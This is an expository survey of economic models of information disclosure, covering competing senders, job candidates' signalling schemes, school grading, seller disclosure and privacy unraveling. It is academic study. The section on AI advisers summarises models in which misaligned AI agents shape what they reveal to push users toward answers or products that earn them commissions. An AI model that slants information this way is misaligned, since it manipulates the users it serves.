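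These conditions don't cover the college's promise if the college also wants to avoid public disapproval, as it does in the model of Dessein and colleagues. The sender's motives also matter. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) notes that earlier results of this kind, by Glazer and Rubinstein and by Sher, concern senders who only want to persuade. In its own model, the sender also wants to inform the receiver, and without commitment, even a small desire to persuade can greatly reduce what the receiver learns.

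With cheap talk, a promise by the receiver can be very useful. When the teacher wants every student placed 0.1 above the right level, the college's average squared error is at best 0.031 without a promise. If the college promised to follow the teacher's recommendation, every student would be placed 0.1 too high, and the error would be only 0.01. The promise is hard to keep, because a college that hears 0.5 knows the right level is 0.4.

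### Disclosing only if the other side does

When both sides have private information, each may be willing to reveal it only if the other does too. In Myerson's bargaining example, an object is worth $0 or $80 to its owner and $100 or $20 to a possible buyer. Some worthwhile trades must fail because the owner is tempted to claim the higher value and the buyer the lower one. Proof of both values would remove that temptation, but an owner who goes first and proves that the object is worth nothing to her invites a very low offer.

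*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies agents that can avoid this risk because they are computer programs able to read each other's code. A program can bind itself to disclose its information only if the other program will do the same. In Myerson's example, both programs could also bind themselves to trade at a price halfway between the two values whenever the buyer's value is higher, and to refuse any trade with a program that won't disclose. Every worthwhile trade then takes place. Eager types expect $30, up from $25 under the second of Myerson's plans, and reluctant types still expect $5.

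DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives sufficient conditions for such agents to reach an efficient outcome without a mediator. In a folk theorem, agents can sustain many different outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who departs from the agreed one. Efficient disclosure is therefore possible, but the agents still have to coordinate on it. Each side also needs evidence that the other can trust, since a program that could invent its private information would gain by disclosing a false value. People who cannot read each other's intentions in code could try to get the same protection by giving their documents to an intermediary who opens both sets or neither.

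## Competition among sources reporting the same facts

A receiver who cannot hold a sender to a promise can often consult another source. Courts hear both sides of a case, and media-ownership rules are based partly on the belief that rival outlets help audiences tell information from persuasion. This section covers sources that all know something about the same question, unlike rivals who each report on themselves.

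### Opposed interests and a naive receiver

Suppose a judge must award damages between 0 and 100. The claimant wants a high award and the defendant a low one. Both know the true loss and can prove it for free. The judge is naive, so she awards 50 unless someone proves another figure. If the loss is 30 and only the claimant can speak, he stays silent and collects 50. If the defendant can speak too, he proves that the loss is 30. If the loss is 70, the claimant proves it. Any mistaken award is either too high or too low, so one party always gains by correcting it, and the judge doesn't need to consider what either might be hiding.

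Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between parties with verifiable information may be unnecessary if the receiver is sophisticated and knows what the parties want, because her scepticism can force them to disclose everything relevant. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. Two competing breweries, for example, would both want to keep customers from learning that beer causes a disease. Opposed interests solve this problem because at least one party who can prove the truth will want it known, whatever it is.

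Opposition can also remove the bad equilibria that remain with a single sender. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) shows that when two opposed sources can prove any true statement about a yes-or-no decision, the receiver decides correctly in every equilibrium. In the earlier example, a prosecutor could get 30 innocent people convicted by saying only that they were near the scene of the crime, but a defence lawyer with proof of their innocence would present it.

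### When a source may have no proof

The argument is weaker if the party who wants the truth known may lack the evidence. Suppose the fact is a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each source independently has a 50% chance of having proof of it. A single source who wants a sceptical receiver to make a high estimate discloses only numbers above 0.41, as in the earlier model of sellers who may know nothing.

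Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in an appendix to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that opposed sources in this position each disclose less than they would alone. Silence does less harm to a source that wants a high estimate, because its opponent might be hiding a high number. In this example, the estimate after silence rises to 0.5, so that source discloses only numbers above 0.5 and its opponent only numbers below it. Two sources that both want a high estimate each disclose more, revealing anything above 0.33, because silence from both is stronger evidence that they are hiding a low number.

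The table gives the receiver's average squared error, which would be 0.083 if she learned nothing. The naive receiver keeps an estimate of 0.5 whenever she hears nothing.

| Who may have proof | Sceptical receiver | Naive receiver |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Two sources on the same side | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| Two opposed sources | 0.042 | 0.042 |

Sceptical and naive receivers both gain from a second source, but they should choose different ones. If both sources are on the same side, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them has proof, and a sceptical receiver can get them to reveal most of what they know. A naive receiver can't get them to do this, so she does better with a second source who opposes the first and will volunteer the low numbers.

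### When more senders cannot reduce information

Sources can also choose what to investigate, as the prosecutor did when he committed to an investigation whose results he had to report. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study several senders who make such choices. They find that competition can raise or lower the amount of information revealed, but cannot lower it if each sender, whatever the others reveal, can add enough to produce any more informative result that the senders could produce together. An outcome then cannot be an equilibrium if some sender would prefer a more informative one, because that sender could bring it about. Equilibrium outcomes are therefore no less informative than what the senders would choose if they colluded, whatever their preferences. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient for this guarantee.

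To see how it can fail, suppose two companies sell the same drug, which has a 50% chance of working. Doctors prescribe it only if they are at least 75% sure that it works. Company A can run a trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and it must publish the result. If A is alone, it runs the trial. The result is positive half of the time, and doctors then become 80% sure that the drug works and prescribe it.

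Company B now enters with a weaker trial. A positive result, which occurs 40% of the time, also makes doctors 80% sure that the drug works, while a negative result leaves them 30% sure. If both companies run independent trials, doctors prescribe only when both results are positive, which happens 27% of the time. If only B runs its trial, they prescribe 40% of the time. A therefore cancels its trial if it expects B to go ahead, and B goes ahead because doctors would not prescribe without a trial. If a prescription is worth 1 when the drug works and −3 when it doesn't, doctors' average gain falls from 0.10 with A's trial alone to 0.08 with B's alone. This outcome is an equilibrium, but there is another in which only A runs its trial, so B's arrival does not always reduce the information doctors receive.

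The condition fails because A's trial is independent of B's. A would like to add evidence after a negative result from B, but its trial could also contradict a positive one. Suppose A could instead run a follow-up only after B's result was negative. A suitable follow-up would raise doctors' confidence from 30% to 80% one time in six and lower it to 20% otherwise. Overall, doctors would then prescribe half the time and know as much as they did before B entered.

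### Sources who spur each other and sources who free-ride

Kartik and colleagues' main results concern senders with independent evidence about a shared question, and they depend on how people expect others to change their minds. Suppose Anne thinks a project has an 80% chance of success and Bob thinks it has a 50% chance. Both are about to see the result of a test that is right 75% of the time, which will move Bob to either 75% or 25%. Anne thinks good news has a 65% chance, so she expects Bob to end up at 57.5% on average, closer to her own view. She would expect a more accurate test to bring him closer still. Kartik and colleagues prove that this is true of any two people who agree on how the evidence is produced but start from different beliefs.

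A sender who hides evidence is in Anne's position, because the receiver's belief differs from what the sender knows. Another source's evidence will partly correct that belief. Whether this encourages disclosure depends on which is costly, disclosing or concealing.

Suppose an adviser earns $1 for each percentage point of the receiver's confidence in a project. The project is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the adviser has evidence that puts the chance of success at either 80% or 20%. Disclosing the evidence costs $55. If the receiver reads silence as bad news, her confidence after silence is 20%, so disclosing good news raises the adviser's income by $60. He therefore discloses good news, and the receiver can guess the outcome correctly 80% of the time.

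A second adviser now joins, with independent evidence that is right 75% of the time and costs nothing to show. If the first adviser hides good news, he expects this evidence to raise the receiver's confidence from 20% to about 31% on average. Proof is now worth only about $49 to him, so he stops paying for it. The receiver then has only the second adviser's evidence and is right 75% of the time, so she is worse off than with the first adviser alone, whichever side the second adviser is on.

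*Concealment* can also be costly. In 2015, the US road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Suppose now that the first adviser has only a 50% chance of holding evidence, can disclose it for free, and expects to pay $25 in penalties if he hides it. If he is the only adviser, he hides bad news 40% of the time. The receiver's confidence after silence is then 45%, exactly 25 points higher than if he had disclosed the bad news. With a second adviser present, he gains less than $25 by hiding bad news, even if the receiver treats his silence as uninformative. He therefore always discloses it, and the receiver benefits from both his greater candour and the second opinion.

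The result is similar if senders can falsify their evidence at a cost. In Kartik and colleagues' model, better information from elsewhere reduces the reward for exaggeration, so senders exaggerate less and reveal more. Each sender therefore reveals more when the other does. If disclosing, hiding and lying all cost nothing, a second sender with independent evidence has no effect on what the first one discloses. These conclusions assume that a sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief. With some other payoffs, disclosure and concealment costs have the opposite effects.

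### When the second source can lie too

Sanesi and Vaccari also model two sources, such as news outlets, that know the same fact and can lie about it, though larger lies reduce their payoff more. Suppose a voter must approve or reject a dam. Its net benefit to her, θ, follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and she wants to approve it only if θ is at least 0. A newspaper that favours the dam knows θ and reports a number. Approval is worth θ + 0.8 to the newspaper, and a false report reduces its payoff by 17.5 times the square of the distance between the report and θ.

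If this newspaper is her only source, there is an equilibrium in which she approves the dam after any report of 0.1 or more. When θ is −0.1, approval is worth 0.7 to the newspaper, and reporting 0.1 costs it

17.5 × 0.2² = 0.7.

It is just willing to lie that far, so it reports 0.1 whenever θ is between −0.1 and 0.1. The average of θ in that range is zero, so the voter is just willing to approve, and she makes a mistake whenever θ is between −0.1 and 0.

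A tougher voter, who approved the dam only after a report of at least 0.214, could avoid this mistake because the newspaper would never find it worthwhile to lie that far about a harmful dam. Every decision would then be right, so a second source could not improve on the outcome. The benefit of competition therefore depends on which equilibrium people play, and standard tests do not settle which one that will be.

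Sanesi and Vaccari propose their own test. It rules out an equilibrium in which a report that many types share is much more persuasive than reports just short of it. If 0.214 persuades the voter comfortably, then 0.213 should persuade her too, and the newspaper would choose the smaller lie. The only equilibrium that passes is the one in which the report barely persuades her. The test also selects a single outcome when there are two opposed sources. The test is an assumption about how people interpret reports, since Bayes' rule alone does not require it.

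Suppose approval is worth θ + 1 to one newspaper and θ − 1 to the other, and a false report lowers a newspaper's payoff by the square of the report's distance from the truth. If only the first newspaper reports, the voter approves every dam with θ above −0.39. If both report, each tells the truth when θ is further than 0.39 from zero. When θ is closer to zero, each chooses at random between telling the truth and exaggerating. The voter follows whichever report is further from zero. She approves fewer harmful dams than she would with the first newspaper alone, but she also rejects some good ones.

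She still gains overall. If she ignored the second newspaper and approved whenever the first reported a positive number, she would never reject a good dam, because the first newspaper never understates a dam's value. She would also approve fewer harmful dams than before, because the threat of contradiction leads the first newspaper to tell the truth about some of them. She can do at least as well by using both reports.

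If the two newspapers are not symmetric, the second might distort more than it corrects. Sanesi and Vaccari prove that the voter gains from the second newspaper if its lying costs are high enough. As those costs rise, its reports become reliable enough that the first newspaper can no longer profit from lying, and mistakes disappear. If the newspapers' biases are equal and opposite, the voter gains whenever lying costs the second newspaper at least as much as the first. The theorem does not imply that every increase in lying costs helps, or that a more biased opponent is a better check.

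When three or more sources know the same fact, there is an equilibrium in which they all tell the truth. The receiver believes the figure that all sources, or all but one, report, so a source that lies alone bears the penalty for lying without changing what the receiver believes. The argument fails if sources coordinate their lies.

The model holds audiences and prices fixed, although new outlets can change both. Sanesi and Vaccari cite evidence that new newspapers can reduce hard-news coverage and political participation.

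### Why better decisions can lower total surplus

In the first dam example, the voter's mistakes benefit the newspaper. Suppose approval is worth θ − 0.1 to an opposing newspaper, whose payoff counts whether or not it reports. The three parties together gain

θ + (θ + 0.8) + (θ − 0.1) = 3θ + 0.7

from approval, which is positive whenever θ is above −0.23. The dams that the voter wrongly approves, with θ between −0.1 and 0, therefore increase the total. The table compares the favourable newspaper reporting alone with a voter who knows the truth, averaged over all possible dams.

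| | Change when the favourable newspaper reports alone |
|---|---|
| Voter | −0.0020 |
| Favourable newspaper, after 0.0186 in lying costs | +0.0113 |
| Opposing newspaper | −0.0060 |
| Total | +0.0033 |

If the opposing newspaper can report and its lying costs are very high, the outcome approaches the one in which the voter knows the truth. She gains 0.0020, but total surplus falls by around 0.2%, from about 1.550 to 1.547. More accurate decisions can therefore lower total surplus, though the loss here is small.

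The result depends on whether the newspaper's stake is a real social benefit. If the 0.8 is a benefit to farmers who need the water, it counts toward total surplus. If it is a payment from the dam's builder, the builder's loss cancels it out, and the voter's mistakes no longer raise total surplus. The ranking also changes if the opponent's stake is at least as large as the advocate's, for instance if approval is worth θ − 0.8 to the opposing newspaper. Every dam with a negative θ then lowers total surplus and harms the voter, and an opponent with high enough lying costs raises both total surplus and the voter's welfare.

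### Sources who each know only part of the answer

Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, drop the assumption that every sender knows the same fact. Each sender sees one part of the truth and knows only the odds for the rest. Their example, two sellers with goods of unknown quality, is closer to rivals reporting on themselves than to two witnesses reporting on one event. If the receiver takes the best action given what she learns, full revelation is an equilibrium only under some prior beliefs. If she first commits to a rule for responding to evidence, she can always make full revelation an equilibrium and get her highest possible payoff.

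The earlier prosecutor example shows why such a promise can work. If the judge bound herself to convict only when guilt was certain, an investigation that also incriminated innocent defendants would produce no convictions, so the prosecutor would choose a perfectly accurate one. But the judge would have to keep her promise even when a defendant was 90% likely to be guilty and she would rather convict.

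### Competition among AI advisers

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much a user can learn from a single AI adviser whose aims differ from the user's. The user guesses the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and the AI wants as many guesses of "yes" as possible. The AI commits to a signalling scheme before seeing the answers. If the answers are independent, the user gains nothing from the scheme that is best for the AI, just as the judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's. If the answers are related, the user can gain, but the average number of correct guesses never exceeds one and a half times what it would be without help.

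Several misaligned advisers might serve a user better than one. Yachbes and Tardos describe a 2025 model by Collina and colleagues in which a user converses with AI agents that are misaligned in different ways. Each agent commits to how it will communicate, and the user responds. In equilibrium, competition can leave the user about as well off as a perfectly aligned adviser would.

The key assumption is that some weighted average of the agents' goals, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own. Suppose one agent wants what the user wants plus a commission on laptops from brand X, and another wants the same plus an equal commission on brand Y. If these are the only two brands, the simple average of the agents' goals ranks the laptops as the user does. If both agents earn commissions only on brand X, every weighted average favours X, so the guarantee no longer applies, and adding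 a third agent with the same bias would not restore it.

No single agent has to be trustworthy for the assumption to hold, but the guarantee applies only if the agents reach an equilibrium, which may be difficult in practice. Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Hossain and colleagues showing that, when several senders choose their signals independently, even finding one sender's best response can be computationally intractable.

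## Competition among candidates reporting on themselves

When ten people apply for one job, each controls the evidence about herself and has nothing to report about the others. This differs from a trial or an election, where rival sources describe the same facts. But the employer still compares the candidates, so how good each one needs to look depends on how good her rivals look.

Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, ask how much an employer loses when each candidate reveals only what helps her own chances. Each candidate commits to a signalling scheme before learning her own quality. The employer knows the schemes, sees the messages and picks the candidate with the highest expected quality given that information. The price of concealment is the payoff the employer would get from knowing every candidate's quality, divided by the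 payoff in the worst equilibrium. The ratio is 1 if the employer loses nothing to concealment and 2 if she loses half of the full-information payoff.

The ratio leaves out the candidates' payoffs. Banerjee and colleagues explain that a candidate's gain may be her pay, which comes from the employer, so her gain and the employer's loss cancel out in total surplus. In other cases, a candidate's satisfaction and the employer's output have no common scale, so they can't be added together.

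### Ten candidates for one job

Suppose each of ten candidates has a 1 in 10 chance of being excellent, independently of the others. An excellent candidate is worth 1 to the employer and an ordinary one is worth 0. An employer who chose blindly would get 0.10 on average. With full information, the employer would choose an excellent candidate whenever there was one, and would get 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, on average.

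Full disclosure is not an equilibrium. If all ten candidates reveal their quality, each has a one in ten chance of getting the job. But if one candidate says nothing while the other nine reveal everything, her posterior mean is 0.1, which is higher than that of any candidate revealed to be ordinary. She gets the job whenever none of the nine is excellent, which has probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

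Everyone staying silent is not an equilibrium either. One candidate could adopt a scheme that, 1% of the time, reveals that she is ordinary. The other 99% of the time, her posterior mean would rise from 0.1 to 0.101, and she would get the job because the other nine would still be at 0.1.

In equilibrium, candidates blur their results by giving some messages to both excellent and ordinary types. Of every 100 candidates with a posterior mean of 0.3, for example, 30 are excellent and 70 are ordinary. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, show that there is exactly one equilibrium in which all candidates use the same scheme. In this example, a candidate's posterior mean is at most s with probability s^(1/9). Her chance of beating nine rivals with a posterior mean of s is therefore

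(s^(1/9))⁹ = s.

A candidate with a posterior mean of 0.3 gets the job 30% of the time, and one with 0.6 gets it 60% of the time. Her posterior means must average 0.1 under any scheme, so her overall chance is 10% whichever scheme she uses, and she has no reason to switch.

The employer's payoff is the average of the highest of the ten posterior means, which is 10/19, or about 0.53. Candidates who care only about getting the job thus give the employer more than three quarters of what full information would add to a blind choice. The ratio of 0.65 to 0.53 is about 1.24. The price of concealment is at least this high, and it might be higher because there might be a worse equilibrium in which candidates use different schemes.

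### Why the loss has a limit

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds 4 if there is one place, all candidates draw their quality from the same distribution, and they care only about getting the place. Quality can take any value from zero upwards. For ten candidates, let A be the average quality of the top tenth of the distribution and B the average quality of the top fifth. The proof has four steps:

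1. The first best is at most A. The candidates' chances of getting the job add up to 1, and the employer could do no better than to give each candidate her tenth of that total when her quality is in the top tenth.
2. In any equilibrium, at least one candidate gets the job no more than a tenth of the time. She could switch to a pass/fail test that she passes when her quality is in the top fifth. A pass would give her a posterior mean of B.
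3. Suppose the highest posterior mean among the ten were below B more than half of the time. Her rivals would then all be below B at least as often. She would pass one time in five and win more than half of those times, which is more than a tenth overall. She would therefore switch, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The highest posterior mean must be B or more at least half of the time, which gives the employer at least B/2.
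4. The top fifth consists of the top tenth and another tenth whose quality is not negative, so B is at least A/2.

The employer therefore gets at least A/4, a quarter of the most that full information could bring. The same argument works for any number of candidates N, with shares of 1/N and 2/N. In the example, A is 1 and B is 0.5, so the proof guarantees the employer 0.25, less than half of the 0.53 he gets.

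The general theorem allows several places, candidates with different distributions of quality, and rewards that rise with quality, such as later promotion. The ratio is then at most 11 + 5√5, about 22.18. The proof considers a candidate who contributes little to the employer's payoff compared with what her best results could offer, and constructs a new message for her that combines strong results now spread over messages that seldom win. If the new message would not help her, the competition must already be good enough to guarantee the employer a fixed share of the first best.

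A guarantee of 1/22 is weak, and the ratio in the worst case that Banerjee and colleagues construct only approaches 2. That case arises when excellence is very rare. In the ten-candidate equilibrium, each excellent candidate gets the job with probability 10/19. With full information, she would get it about 65% of the time, because she would sometimes lose to another excellent candidate. If each candidate's chance of excellence were 1 in 1,000, her equilibrium probability would still be 10/19, but full information would make her almost certain to get the job, which is 1.89 times as likely. With more candidates and even rarer excellence, this ratio approaches 2. The true worst case for the general model lies between 2 and 22.19.

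### Harmful candidates and missing equilibria

The ratio of the employer's payoff with full information to its payoff in equilibrium has no upper limit if the employer may hire someone who does harm. Suppose everyone in the ten-candidate example is worth 0.526 less, so an excellent candidate is worth 0.474 and an ordinary one −0.526, and the employer must hire someone. The candidates' ranking and schemes stay the same. The employer's payoff falls to about 0.0003 in equilibrium and 0.125 with full information, a ratio of nearly 400. A slightly larger reduction in the candidates' worth could make the ratio as high as one likes.

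Allowing the employer to leave the job empty would not restore the limit. Suppose a single candidate is worth 1 with probability 30% and −1 otherwise. Like the prosecutor facing the judge, she would choose a scheme that left the employer only just willing to hire her. The employer's average gain would be zero, compared with 0.3 under full information.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a contest that has no equilibrium. Au and Kawai prove that one exists when identical candidates care only about being selected, and Banerjee and colleagues cite work by Du and others for the same result when candidates differ. If rewards also depend on quality, an equilibrium may not exist when particular quality levels have positive probability. Nobody knows whether one always exists when quality varies continuously.

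Banerjee and colleagues therefore study two variants that have an equilibrium. In one, candidates choose from a finite list of schemes, and the bound is about 22.46 if the list is fine enough. In the other, the employer sees each message with random error, and the original bound still holds if the error is small.

### More rivals

Au and Kawai find that each candidate reveals more as the number of rivals grows, approaching full disclosure. The table applies their equilibrium to candidates who each have a 1 in 10 chance of excellence.

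| Number of candidates | Employer's payoff in equilibrium | With full information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.03 |

A lone candidate gets the job whatever she reveals, so she loses nothing by concealing information. With a few candidates, the employer has a choice but poor information for making it. With twenty, someone usually looks very good, so a candidate who makes a middling impression is rarely hired. The candidates' disclosure schemes then identify 82% of excellent candidates with certainty.

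### Schools that choose how to grade

Schools compete in a similar way when they decide how much their grades reveal. *Grade Inflation and Education Quality* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2012) models two schools with one graduate each and an employer who wants the abler one. Suppose school A's graduate has a 40% chance of being able and school B's has a 20% chance.

In equilibrium, A's grades leave the employer's estimate of the probability that its graduate is able equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.8. B cannot match this because its graduates are weaker on average. Half of the time, B's grades reveal that its graduate is not able, and otherwise they are as persuasive as A's. A's graduate gets the job 75% of the time, compared with 60% if grades revealed everything. The employer hires an able graduate 47% of the time, compared with 52% if grades revealed everything. The employer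 and B would therefore prefer fully revealing grades, while A benefits from vague ones. *Competition in Information Disclosure*, a working paper, finds more generally that a sender reveals more when it faces a stronger opponent.

These comparisons take the schools' quality as given. Boleslavsky and Cotton mainly argue that vague grades can lead schools to teach better. With fully revealing grades, each extra percentage point of quality raises a school's chance of placing its graduate by half a point, whatever its rival does. With strategic grades, better schools can also make their weak graduates look more convincing. If each school's graduate has a 25% chance of being able, an extra point of quality then raises the chance of placement by two points.

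Suppose producing an able graduate with probability q costs each school q², and a placement is worth 1 to the school. The table also includes a ban on grades, under which the employer picks the graduate of the better school. Each school then chooses its quality at random to avoid being narrowly outdone.

| Grades | Average quality | Employer's chance of an able graduate | Each school's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
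| Fully revealing | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Chosen by the schools | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |

The employer does best with no grades and worst with fully revealing ones. But if an able graduate is worth 1 to the employer, the employer and the two schools together get 1.31 with fully revealing grades, 1.17 with strategic grades and 0.80 with none, because the schools spend more on the contest than the employer gains from it. Leaving out the senders' payoffs, as the price of concealment does, would therefore reverse the ranking. Counting what graduates gain from a better education could reverse it again.

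The employer's gain also requires the schools to be fairly evenly matched. If quality cost school B a hundred times as much as school A, A would face little competition and would invest less under strategic grading. The employer would then get an able graduate 16% of the time, compared with 25% under honest grading.

Field evidence suggests caution about lenient grading. Piedmont Exedra's *There are 2 types of grade inflation* (2026) describes research by Denning and colleagues, using data from Los Angeles and Maryland, which found that students who faced lower grading standards later earned slightly less. But the research does not test whether competition over grades makes schools invest more.

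### Sellers who must first attract visitors

Unlike an employer who reads every application, a shopper has to decide which shops to visit. *Attraction versus Persuasion* (2018) examines sellers who advertise how much buyers can learn from a visit, for example by offering a test drive or a free trial. Each new visit takes the buyer a little effort, but returning to an earlier shop takes none. Prices are fixed. A seller who reveals less may persuade a larger share of its visitors to buy, but it attracts fewer visitors.

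Suppose each of two shops has a product that suits the buyer with probability 60%. If she could see both shops' information for free, full disclosure would not be an equilibrium, because a shop could raise its share of sales from 50% to 58% by mixing a few of its good results with all of its bad ones, so that its bad results looked slightly better than its rival's. In equilibrium, the buyer gets a suitable product 79% of the time, compared with 84% under full disclosure.

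Now suppose each visit costs her 0.01. If one shop reveals everything and the other does not, she goes first to the one that does. She visits the other only if the first product doesn't suit her, so the less open shop makes at most 40% of sales. Both shops therefore reveal everything. She makes 1.4 visits on average and gains 0.84 − 0.014 = 0.826, more than she got when visits were free. She would be better off with free visits and vaguer sellers only if each visit cost more than about 0.034.

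With n shops, the best alternative to full disclosure is to be the buyer's last resort and sell only when every other product fails. If each product suits her with probability μ, full disclosure is an equilibrium when

(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1/n.

With two sellers, μ must be at least 50%, but with ten it need only be about 23%. Au and Whitmeyer find that below the threshold, otherwise identical sellers choose at random how much to reveal. They point to antivirus companies, whose free trials lasted 7, 14 or 30 days. This variation fits the model, but differences in the companies' products or costs could also explain it.

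Sellers must also be able to advertise what information a visit will provide. If the buyer learns this only on arrival, a shop can't attract more visitors by revealing more. Each shop then reveals nothing useful, and she buys from the first one she enters. With the numbers above, her gain falls from 0.826 to 0.59.

Limited attention can have a similar benefit to a visiting cost. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) models two senders and a receiver who decides how closely to study the information they offer. If studying it takes little effort, the senders never both offer full information in equilibrium. If it takes enough effort, both can offer full information, provided average quality is neither very high nor very low. The receiver then does best to study one sender and ignore the other.

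Full disclosure is less certain when searching is harder for some buyers than for others. In *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search*, Hwang and Hwang (2025) find that intense competition in such markets leads to "upper censorship", in which sellers reveal low values exactly and group high ones together.

### Choosing which fact to show

Sellers who know a buyer's tastes can choose which facts to show her. A ski resort might advertise family activities to parents and parties to younger people. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models products with two attributes and a buyer who has time to learn about only one. A seller without personal data shows an attribute at random, and a seller with data shows the one the buyer will like better.

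Suppose each attribute is worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, with all values equally likely. If she sees an attribute worth 0.8 that the seller picked at random, she expects the other to be worth 0.5. If she knows that the seller picked the better one, she expects the other to be worth 0.4, because it must lie between 0 and 0.8, so she learns about both attributes from seeing one. The table shows her average gain, which under fixed prices is the value of the product without subtracting the price. Production is free, and under personalised pricing each seller knows how much she expects to like every product.

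| | Attribute shown at random | Better attribute shown |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, same fixed price | 1.167 | 1.200 |
| Two sellers, personalised prices | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| Three sellers, personalised prices | 1.000 | 1.029 |

With fixed prices, selective disclosure helps the buyer choose and brings her halfway to the 1.233 she would get if she could study both attributes of each product. With personalised prices, the winning seller only has to match what she would gain from the next-best product. Selective disclosure makes the two products seem more different, so the winner can charge more and she loses overall. Adding a third seller increases competition enough to restore her gain.

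A buyer who doesn't realise that sellers disclose selectively will overestimate every product. If the sellers are alike and prices are fixed, this does no harm, because she still picks the product with the best visible attribute. But a monopolist that sets a personalised price can exploit her mistake. If she has no alternative, she will pay 1.17 on average for products worth 1.

Hoffmann and colleagues also show that requiring consent for data collection can leave a buyer worse off. Suppose there is one seller, and the buyer has an alternative worth 0.6 after allowing for the fixed price. The seller would make a sale 90% of the time by showing her an attribute at random, but only 84% of the time if she knows it is using her data to choose which attribute to show. It would therefore like to promise not to collect her data. Without a consent rule, she can't check that promise, and if she believed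 it, the seller could secretly collect the data and make a sale 99% of the time. She therefore expects selective disclosure and gains 1.032 on average. A consent rule lets the seller prove that it has no data, which lowers her average gain to 1.005.

This problem disappears if there are enough sellers, because each needs to look exceptionally good to win. In this example two are enough, since a seller that publicly gave up its data while its rival kept using data would make 48% of sales instead of 50%. Consent rules are more useful to buyers who don't suspect selective disclosure, when sellers can personalise prices and face little competition.

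### When candidates' qualities are related

Banerjee and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the candidates' qualities are independent of each other. That is unlikely if, for example, two companies seek investment for products based on the same new technology. A successful trial by one company is evidence that the technology works, which also makes the other company look better.

*Competitive Disclosure of Correlated Information* (Au and Kawai, 2021) identifies two opposing effects when two senders, such as companies, have qualities that tend to rise and fall together. A company with a good result should expect its rival to have one too, so good news is less likely to win. This "good-news curse" can make companies less willing to disclose. But the receiver also favours the company that looked stronger at the outset, and this handicap encourages more aggressive disclosure. The handicap outweighs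 the curse if the companies' expected qualities differ and the correlation is high. As the correlation approaches its maximum, both companies reveal everything.

Related qualities among candidates can therefore increase or reduce disclosure, and the bound of 22.19 does not cover such cases. They can also reduce the loss from choosing without information. If all ten job candidates were certain to have the same quality, the employer would lose nothing by choosing at random.

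### Whether candidates can keep to a scheme

The other assumption behind the price of concealment is that candidates follow their schemes after learning their quality. With cheap talk instead, the employer in the ten-candidate example would learn nothing and get 0.10, so the ratio would be 6.5.

With hard evidence and no commitment, every excellent candidate would prove her quality, as the prosecutor proved guilt, and the employer would get the full 0.65. He would not need to be sceptical, because any candidate with proof would look better than a silent one.

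A school is more likely than an individual applicant to be able to commit, because it grades many students and employers can learn its habits. Boleslavsky and Cotton suggest that an accreditation agency could check whether schools follow their stated policies. But teachers assign the grades, and they may have other aims. The American Economic Association's *Should schools implement tougher grading standards?* (2015) describes how Wellesley College capped the average grade in each department at 3.33 in 2004. Grades fell in departments that had been above the cap, so the college could influence its teachers. However, students gave those departments' professors lower ratings, and some of the change in grades later reversed. Princeton abandoned its grade deflation policy in 2014 after students complained that it increased stress and competition.

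## Effects on people outside the exchange

A disclosure has an external effect, or externality, when it changes the welfare of someone who neither made nor received it. It can change how people interpret others' silence, reveal facts about similar people, or change how rivals behave. The sender and receiver have no reason to consider these effects, so they may both favor a disclosure that does net harm to society or oppose one that would bring a net benefit.

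### When one person's openness changes another's silence

*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes an American car insurer that offers drivers a discount of up to 25% if they let a monitor record how they drive. Drivers can decline, but Peppet argues that once safe drivers share their data, insurers can treat a refusal as a sign of bad driving, so everyone may eventually have to share. Giving people more control over their data does not solve this, because companies can reward those who use that control to disclose. He quotes an executive of a company that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of Leon: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

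Suppose equal numbers of drivers cost an insurer $500, $600 and $700 a year, and competing insurers charge each driver what they expect that driver to cost. Without monitors, everyone pays $600. Then insurers offer a monitor that proves a driver's cost, but each driver would pay $93 to avoid being watched. The $500 drivers accept the monitor because it saves them $100, which leaves them $7 better off. The premium for everyone else rises to $650, the average cost of the remaining drivers. A $600 driver would save only $50 by accepting the monitor, so she refuses and pays $50 more than before, although neither her driving nor her privacy has changed. The $500 drivers don't take this loss into account when they sign up.

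The $93 estimate comes from *Buying Data from Consumers*, in which Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a voluntary monitoring programme with data on more than a million drivers. They inferred it from drivers' choices, so it includes the effort of careful driving and the bother of deciding as well as lost privacy. They conclude that this reluctance, helped by competition, kept the group of unmonitored drivers from unraveling. The example has another equilibrium, in which insurers charge silent drivers $700 and the $600 drivers therefore share too. But a single insurer could not bring this about by raising its own price for silent drivers to $700, because a rival would offer them $650.

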